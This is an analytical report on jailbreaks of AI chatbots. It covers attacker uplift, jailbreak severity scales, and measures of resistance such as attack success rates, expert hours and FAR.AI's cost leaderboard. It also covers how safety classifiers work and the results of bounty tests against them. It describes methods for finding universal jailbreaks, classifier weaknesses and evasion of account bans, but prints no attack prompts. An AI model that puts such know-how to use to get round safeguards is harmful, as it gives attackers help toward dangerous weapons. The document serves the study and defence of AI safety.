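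## How much does a successful jailbreak give an attacker?

A forbidden answer helps an attacker only if it adds to what the attacker could have done without it. Researchers call this addition uplift. One way to define it is as the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative).

Uplift is how much a jailbreak raises an attacker's chance of success compared with their best alternative. If that alternative is a search engine, and someone has a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack with it and a 15 per cent chance with a jailbroken chatbot, the uplift is 5 percentage points. The best alternative may also be a textbook, a hacking tool, a knowledgeable friend or another chatbot. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall security depends heavily on the least secure advanced models an attacker can reach. A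 complete jailbreak of one chatbot may give almost no uplift if another answers the same questions freely.

Uplift also depends on the attacker. An experienced team that would have succeeded anyway may only save time, which the formula leaves out. To estimate uplift, researchers need to compare how people do at the same task with and without the model. The GAO's test had no such comparison, so it could not measure uplift.

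### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots as well as the web, and 76 to use the web alone. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

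The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training, goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions for the experiments. The chatbot group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so this group was in roughly the same position as an attacker who has got past the classifiers without making the answers worse.

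The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people did so in the chatbot group (5.2 per cent) and five in the web group (6.6 per cent), so the measured uplift, as defined above, was minus 1.4 percentage points. Chance could easily explain this difference, and the result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

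The chatbots did seem to help with parts of the work. In one task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the web group, and the chatbot group finished about six days earlier. The chatbot group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they estimated an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. Multiplying the web group's 6.6 per cent by 1.32 would give 8.7 per cent, an uplift of about two percentage points.

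The chatbots often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because video shows hand technique better than text. Over the eight weeks, participants with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

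### Why the trial cannot settle the question for 2026

The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent of the web group and 40.4 per cent of the chatbot group would complete the central tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, of 12 and 27 per cent, but these were also far too high. The researchers calculate that, at the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

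The models are also out of date. The participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 from the start, but GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since models, the tools built around them and people's skill in using them are all likely to improve. But the trial may overstate what a novice could achieve, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to join the steps into a single project. The trial provides no evidence about trained biologists, who worried several of the experts consulted by the New York Times more than amateurs did.

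Tests of written work have found a much larger effect. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which non-experts wrote instructions for an experiment with viruses. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions, compared with those who used only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54 per cent of the model group would have.

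This is compatible with the results of the laboratory trial, because someone can write good instructions and still lack the skill to carry them out. But the institute also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In their trial, Hong and colleagues checked this for only one task, growing cells, and found that heavier use did not predict success. The institute's report gives no figures for its laboratory studies, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

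In August 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim about Claude Fable 5. It said its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" in biology, meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. It also said the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic was explaining why it had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It gave no success rates or comparison group, so the claim is weaker evidence than a controlled trial, but it concerns a model released about a year after Claude Opus 4.

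Anthropic also considered sophisticated attackers, including state weapons programmes. Without its safeguards, a chatbot from 2026 could give a trained team a great deal of help, even though one from 2025 may have given a student little help in the laboratory. When the biology classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says is less capable in biology. A jailbreak therefore gives an attacker at most the difference between Fable 5's help and what Opus 5 would have given anyway.

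### Answers that get worse under a jailbreak

Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse, because the model has to interpret a disguised request or disguise its own answer while solving the problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this loss for two jailbreaks of a kind that had defeated an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers. They compared Claude Opus 4's accuracy with and without the jailbreaks on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

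The model's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent under the other. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would give about 25 per cent. The model therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first jailbreak and about a seventh under the second.

Errors matter most to people who can't recognise them. A trained chemist may notice that a quantity is wrong, but a beginner may waste weeks or be injured. The GTG-1002 attackers had the expertise to check Claude's findings for errors.

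But developers can't rely on this loss as a defence. Cunningham and colleagues found that it varied greatly between the two jailbreaks, and warn that attackers can probably develop others that reduce answer quality less. The UK AI Security Institute says that the universal jailbreaks its testers have found produce forbidden information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Those testers are specialists, and a beginner's jailbreak might degrade the answers more. The institute also cautions that how often a model complies with harmful requests may not indicate the risk, because it doesn't measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

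### Attacks with several steps

Companies and some security specialists point out that an attacker who gets a good answer still faces other barriers. The more of those barriers the chatbot can help with, the less reassuring this is. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing the attack is then 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The table shows how different kinds of help would change that chance. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

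| Help from the chatbot | Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.1% |
| A lot of help with one step | 90% at one step, 50% at the other four | 5.6% |
| Some help with every step | 70% | 16.8% |

If an attack requires five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is 3.1 per cent. Help with a single step can at most double that to 6.3 per cent, by making the step certain. When a chatbot provides only a recipe, the attacker must still obtain materials, build a device and avoid notice, and these barriers provide most of the protection. If the attacker has almost no chance of completing one step, such as getting into a suitable laboratory, the overall chance stays close to zero however much the chatbot helps with the others.

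The argument is much weaker if the chatbot helps throughout. Raising the chance of success at each of the five steps from 50 to 70 per cent multiplies the overall chance by more than five. The GAO's platforms helped with more than one step, though the physical work remained.

The UK AI Security Institute found that models released up to October 2025 still struggled with realistic, multi-stage simulated cyberattacks. By 2026, however, AI agents were doing nearly all the work of extracting data in one of the ShinyHunters cases.

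Small percentages can also matter if many people try or the possible harm is very large. In the illustration, if 1,000 people attempted the attack, about 31 would succeed without help, 56 with a lot of help at one step and 168 with some help at every step. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, even the rise from 31 to 56 would be alarming.

Real steps are rarely independent, because a person with the skill and patience for one is more likely to manage the next, so multiplying separate estimates can mislead. In the novice trial, a 1.42-fold gain on each of three typical tasks would multiply to about 2.9-fold, but the estimated gain for the three central tasks together was 1.32-fold.

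Attackers can often repeat a failed step too. If each try has a 50 per cent chance of success, two tries give a 75 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker with two tries at each of five such steps would have a 24 per cent chance of completing them all without any chatbot. Another attempt to break into a computer may cost almost nothing, whereas buying more chemicals costs money and may attract attention.

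To apply this reasoning to real attacks, researchers would need to measure how much a model helps at each stage. Most evaluations of AI's ability to support cyberattacks have not done this. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes existing efforts as ad hoc, with no systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack.

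### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's rating is the sum of its scores on four axes: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

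A jailbreak that gives an attacker no capability gain (also called uplift) scores CJS-0 regardless of other factors, such as how many requests it works on. The score is also lower if only some of the model's outputs are effective, because the attacker then needs expert judgement to identify which ones.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would be rated higher than the same jailbreak today. It would now be rated CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

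Version 1.0 of the Frontier Model Forum's framework, published in November 2026, works in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two schemes strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though it could not confirm that the company helped write the new one. Kumari reports that the Forum will test its framework against different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until then, according to Tom's Hardware.

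| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 3 if the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one specific action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
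| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0 if an expert has to steer the model; 3 if a novice can use it to run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public | 0 if it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |
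| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum's top score for capability gain is based on a comparison between the jailbroken model and one with no safeguards, so a technique that makes the answers much worse should score lower. Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, so neither applies to a bypass of Fable 5's biology safeguards.

Other scoring methods can leave out uplift. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines the share of companies and models that a technique affects, the share of subjects it works on and the fidelity of the answers. In one worked example, a technique affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80 per cent. It scores 6.95 out of 10. The score would be the same whether or not the answers were available elsewhere.

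### When a serious bypass counts as nothing

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools keeps developers from treating every forbidden answer as an emergency. For example, attackers can already pay black-market services to overwhelm a website with traffic, so a jailbreak that only gets a model to do the same would, according to Tom's Hardware, score zero for capability gain under the Forum's framework.

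However, comparing a jailbreak with what attackers can get elsewhere can also hide a serious failure. Suppose that users can jailbreak three companies' chatbots to write the same dangerous attack code, which is not available anywhere else. Each company can cite the other two chatbots as alternatives and rate the advantage its own jailbreak gives an attacker at zero. All three ratings would follow the rules, and each company would have little reason to act first, even though fixing all three chatbots would stop attackers from getting the code.

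A rating can also fall without anyone repairing the safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months, so an exceptional ability could be available in a freely downloadable model within a year. A jailbreak that unlocked it would then give no capability gain. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question before either scale appeared.

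Developers also have an interest in the choice of comparison. Anthropic had defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could find the same flaws, and such a finding would probably score zero on its scale. The argument may be right, but a company that rates its own product can choose the alternatives. A low rating may also distract from a weakness in the safeguard, since a technique that now yields only public information might yield something new from the company's next model. Gleave argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they target high-risk subjects.

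Both schemes make some allowance for this. The Forum stresses that a zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and expects companies to handle such cases through their usual policies and security practices. Anthropic lets reviewers raise a rating but not lower it. They might raise one if a jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It is less clear whether they could raise a rating after a zero for capability gain had stopped the scoring. Scoring the gain over tools without AI separately from the gain over other AI models would deal with the case of the three chatbots, because each jailbreak would still score high on the first.

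## How is resistance to jailbreaks measured, and is it rising?

Testers measure a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks in three main ways. They calculate the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer (the attack success rate), time how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, or estimate what finding one would cost. The results can differ widely. In 2026, one group ran 1,500 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, while another group found one in six hours.

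### What a success rate depends on

An attack success rate depends on the requests, the techniques, the number of attempts and the grader. GPT-4's rate rose from 3 to 94 per cent when Wei and colleagues changed only the technique. Companies also change their tests. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its standard jailbreak test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts during the conversation (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026), so its scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

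*Risk Under Pressure* criticises the usual practice of giving every attack the same number of attempts. One attack may need a single typed message and another a long computer search, so the computing they use can differ by orders of magnitude. The paper proposes counting the total calculations an attacker has to perform. A safeguard that fails only after an enormous search may still deter most people, even if the attack's final success rate is high.

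A low success rate can also be misleading, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
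| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A chatbot that resists 99 per cent of attempts would give a harmful answer to most people who tried 100 times, and software can send 100 requests in minutes.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a technique has a 1 per cent success rate because it always works on one request in a hundred and never works on the rest. Someone who wants an answer to one of the other 99 would never get it by repeating the technique. But an attacker who studies each refusal and changes the wording may do better with every attempt. The formula also assumes that attackers can recognise a correct answer when they get one, which a beginner often can't.

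### What closing accounts changes

The provider of a hosted chatbot can close an attacker's account before the attacker has made many attempts. Suppose each failed attempt leads to closure with probability *q*, and let *S* be the chance that the user succeeds before losing the account. The user succeeds at the first attempt with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the attempt fails but the account stays open, and the user is back at the start. So *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*, which gives

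*S* = *p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and each failure carries a 20 per cent chance of closure, *S*, the chance of eventually succeeding, is 4.8 per cent even for a user who never gives up. If the chance of closure is only 1 per cent, *S* rises to about 50 per cent.

Companies don't publish the value of *q*, and it is unlikely to be constant. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, an account whose activity reaches a certain risk threshold may go to a more thorough automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then restrict, suspend or ban the account. A user might therefore make many attempts safely before reaching the threshold. OpenAI can also move an account to stricter blocking, which would lower *p* for later attempts.

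The formula's bigger weakness is that it covers only one account. Each new account gives the attacker another 4.8 per cent chance, so someone who opens ten has a 39 per cent chance of at least one success, and someone who opens fifteen has a 52 per cent chance. The attacker in Canada needed only a second account to return to ChatGPT after a ban, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen customer key.

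Account closure matters more when an attacker needs many answers. OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single bad response in biology because it expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps. Suppose a technique works on half of all attempts and each failure carries a 20 per cent risk of closure. The attacker has an 83 per cent chance of getting one answer before losing the account, but only a 16 per cent chance of getting ten. If the technique works 95 per cent of the time, the chance of getting ten answers rises to 90 per cent. Testers therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

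### Expert hours at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In May 2024, it reported that jailbreaks had almost completely defeated the safeguards of four models.

The UK AI Security Institute later compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, because a publicly known attack worked. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The institute calls this a roughly 40-fold increase in effort and attributes such progress to extra layers of protection and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The comparison shows that much stronger safeguards were possible, but two systems are too few to show how quickly the industry as a whole was improving.

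The improvement was also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies described one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

The institute ran a public competition with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked many models. Models that scored higher on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, tended to be slightly more resistant, but GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

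Davies calls the time taken a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill and prior knowledge, and his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders have made progress. If better testers still need 5 hours, the safeguards have probably improved. The figure also measures the time needed to invent an attack, not to copy one, and a beginner would probably need far longer than an expert to invent it.

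### The institute's results in 2026

The institute's 2026 tests of OpenAI's models focused on cybersecurity. The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. An expert needed six hours to develop it. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute was misconfigured, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

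Other outside testers attacked GPT-5.5 before its release in April. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak these testers had found and verified. In biology, experts could still get the model to give harmful answers, but a separate monitoring system caught the most important cases. Both results show that OpenAI could stop attacks it already knew about, but they provide less evidence about whether it could stop new ones.

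Over several rounds, the institute attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.6, released that summer, and OpenAI repaired them. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. According to OpenAI, the testers could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of its policy and saw immediately how it had classified each message. A real attacker would lack this help and would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

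OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using as much computing as one Nvidia A100 processor would provide in about 80 years. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10 per cent, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. That result applies only to this attack, and the institute's experts still found others.

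The 2026 results show that experts with good access can still find a universal cyber jailbreak for a leading model within a working day. The six hours it took for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that progress has stopped since the earlier test, which took seven. That test covered biology, which developers usually protect more heavily, and the testers were different.

Training a model to refuse has not produced steady improvement either. On OpenAI's set of the most severe biology requests, the share of responses it judged safe fell slightly, from 95.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless biology requests that the model wrongly refused also fell, from 8.3 to 1.1 per cent. These figures exclude the separate monitoring system, so the complete product may still have become safer.

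OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, citing its own tests and a programme of internal and external testing. The higher refusal rate it published for Astra supports the claim, but a refusal rate does not show how many hours an expert would need to jailbreak the model.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published on 29 July 2026, gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen.

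They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half were more general but plainly harmful. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 to see whether it reached the 75 per cent needed to count as universal.

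| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one | $58 | $278 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| Estimated cost: chemistry | $102 | $307 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| Estimated cost: biology | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
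| Estimated cost: radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| Estimated cost: explosives | $164 | $316 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| Estimated cost: cyber | $206 | $581 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

The average cost is what the researchers spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The estimates for each domain answer a slightly different question: what would an attacker spend to find just one? Timm and colleagues imagine someone who tries combinations in random order, drops the weak ones after 8 requests and tests the promising ones on about 100. Roughly, the cost is

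price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

They also adjust for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. Their estimates depend heavily on the attacker's method. Without the quick first test, the cost for Gemini in cybersecurity rises from $581 to about $6,200. The models' ranking stayed the same in every setting tested.

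The $14,200 figure is a lower limit that depends on how many combinations the researchers tested. If 0.3 per cent of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none only about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers found none, so they can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 0.3 per cent, and they convert that limit into a minimum cost. The real cost could be much higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind.

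The newest model was not always safer. In biology, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released earlier, had none in any domain.

### How far to trust the prices

The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for comparing models, but someone without that software could spend much more time or money, and an experienced attacker could spend less. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that the random search had found.

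FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is less careful than the technical report. It claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. But that figure is an average over jailbreaks that needed to be universal in only one domain, and the researchers found none for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also puts the price of cyber attacks on Grok at $24, whereas the technical report estimates $206 for a single attacker. The lower figure is probably an average over all the jailbreaks found in that domain.

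An AI model graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against their own on 600 examples. It wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of the unsuccessful attempts as jailbreaks, so the high totals for Grok and Gemini are unlikely to be the result of false positives. But it missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. If that one-third rate held for every technique, a technique that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 48, below the 54 needed to count as universal. A technique could still pass, as ten did in biology for Grok 4.3. Even so, the zeros for biology are weaker evidence of resistance than the zeros for cybersecurity, where the grader missed about 11 per cent of jailbreaks.

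The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, but they argue that checking would not change the comparison because the gap between the models was so large. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, describes the test as deliberately easier than it could have been, since it left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. A model with no universal jailbreak has therefore met only a minimum standard.

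### Why the tests seem to contradict each other

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK institute found several, including one that worked on all of OpenAI's cyber test requests. The findings probably differ because FAR.AI sent fixed combinations of known techniques, whereas the institute's experts could develop new ones and, for GPT-5.6, watch how the safeguards responded. The results suggest that these models resist most attacks a person could copy from the internet but not those of a well-informed specialist.

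The Wall Street Journal's report on Cisco's biological weapons tests appeared in the same week as the leaderboard and seemed to conflict with it, since FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models it tested. But only Cisco's attackers could adapt to the replies, and the two tests set different standards for success. Cisco's longer attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 11 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 69 per cent chance of at least one success, but FAR.AI would not count the technique as universal.

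Also in July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny claimed to have a technique that worked against all models. The claim remains unverified. To compare it with the tests, outsiders would need to know which requests and model versions Pliny tried, how often the technique worked and who judged the answers.

### The weakest available model

FAR.AI argues that security depends on the weakest model within reach, assuming that an attacker refused by one chatbot will probably try others. The attacker may then give up, attract attention or find a model that helps. The leaderboard supports this argument for chemistry, explosives and cybersecurity, where the estimated cost of jailbreaking the weakest of the four models was about $100 to $200.

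The argument holds only if the model with weaker safeguards is capable enough to help with the attack, which FAR.AI did not measure. If Claude Fable 5 can do something in cybersecurity that Grok 4.5 can't, a cheap jailbreak of Grok does not replace an expensive one of Claude. In biology, the random search found no cheap jailbreak for any of the four models, and the least protected model an attacker can reach may be an older one or one that anyone can download.

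FAR.AI considers the gap fixable because some companies already use defences against every class of attack that worked in its tests. The best results followed more than a year of work on layered safeguards. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave was until recently fairly pessimistic about building effective defences. The leaderboard gives some reason for optimism about common attacks, but it does not measure how many harmless requests the stronger systems block.

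### Open-weight and closed models

The institute has seen much less progress with open-weight models, whose users can remove or switch off the safeguards. Its experts broke these models much faster than the best-defended closed ones, although some closed models were about as easy to break.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot close an attacker's account, so *q* is zero and the second formula gives *S* = 1. An attacker with any chance of success per attempt will eventually succeed if they keep trying, so a low success rate per attempt provides little protection.

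Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones. It is not yet clear how precisely this works. Recovering knowledge the model never learned is harder than removing a refusal, but a user could still supply some of that knowledge from other sources.

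The institute expects strong safeguards on the most capable closed models only to delay misuse, because building a model with any given ability becomes cheaper over time. It calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare for the same ability to become widely available. The buffer could be as short as four months, based on the institute's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

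## How do safety classifiers work, and how well have they held?

Safety classifiers provide much of the protection against expert attackers on hosted chatbots. A classifier can stop a harmful answer partway through, which helps compensate for refusals that depend on only the first few tokens of a response. Anthropic has described two generations of its classifiers, with test results for each, in papers published a year apart.

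### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and block. In chemistry, for example, the allowed list includes school-level explanations and the properties of household chemicals, and the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers consider the allowed list essential for limiting false positives.

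A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers have these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and use a model to invent further attacks. They also add harmless text from contractors, so that the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for attackers to supply them.

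The first generation used two classifiers, both of them language models with extra training for this task. One read the user's request. The other read the answer as the chatbot wrote it, and after each token estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the answer stopped. The estimate after token *t* was

*p*ₜ = max(σ(*z*₁), σ(*z*₂), …, σ(*z*ₜ)).

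Here *z*₁ is the classifier's raw score at the first token, *z*₂ its score at the second, and so on. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The formula keeps the highest value so far because the system can't reverse a decision to stop. Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, so the researchers started with each token's own score and moved gradually to the maximum.

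### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that pays outside testers to find security flaws for its clients. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They received ten questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one technique that got detailed answers to all ten. A model graded each answer against key facts from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half the average for the unprotected model's answers.

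The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours. None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

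Participants earned the highest scores mostly by exploiting the grading. Some reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points for their length. The half-detail results therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help the participants obtained. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a software fault had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, but a real attacker could still have used the fault.

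Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak. He thought a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because they were mainly concerned about non-experts, who would need accurate help with many steps and could not recognise mistakes.

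In a simplified calculation, they assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer at 60 per cent of steps, the best participant's rate, and partial information at the rest. If the steps are independent, the chance of a detailed answer at all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But an attacker who already knows eight of the steps needs detailed answers for only two, and has a 36 per cent chance of getting both. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers who already have some training.

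### A version people could use

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built smaller classifiers with a longer list of allowed content and narrowed their scope to chemical weapons. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, these classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

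In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant. The extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. When the researchers used the same methods to cover all CBRN weapons, the classifiers wrongly blocked about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

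These results came from different systems. The prototype withstood two months of human attacks but blocked nearly half of ordinary use. The practical version blocked little extra, but the paper tested it only with generated prompts and recorded attacks. The 4.4 per cent figure therefore does not measure how well that version would withstand people, who can study a defence and adapt.

The researchers also compared the layers on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, and the classifiers provided nearly all the protection. The prompts drew a harmful answer from the unprotected model in only about 16 per cent of cases, probably because many participants had altered the questions so much. Refusal training reduced this only to about 14 per cent. Adding the classifier on requests cut it to 2 per cent, and adding the one on answers cut it to 0.5 per cent.

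### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

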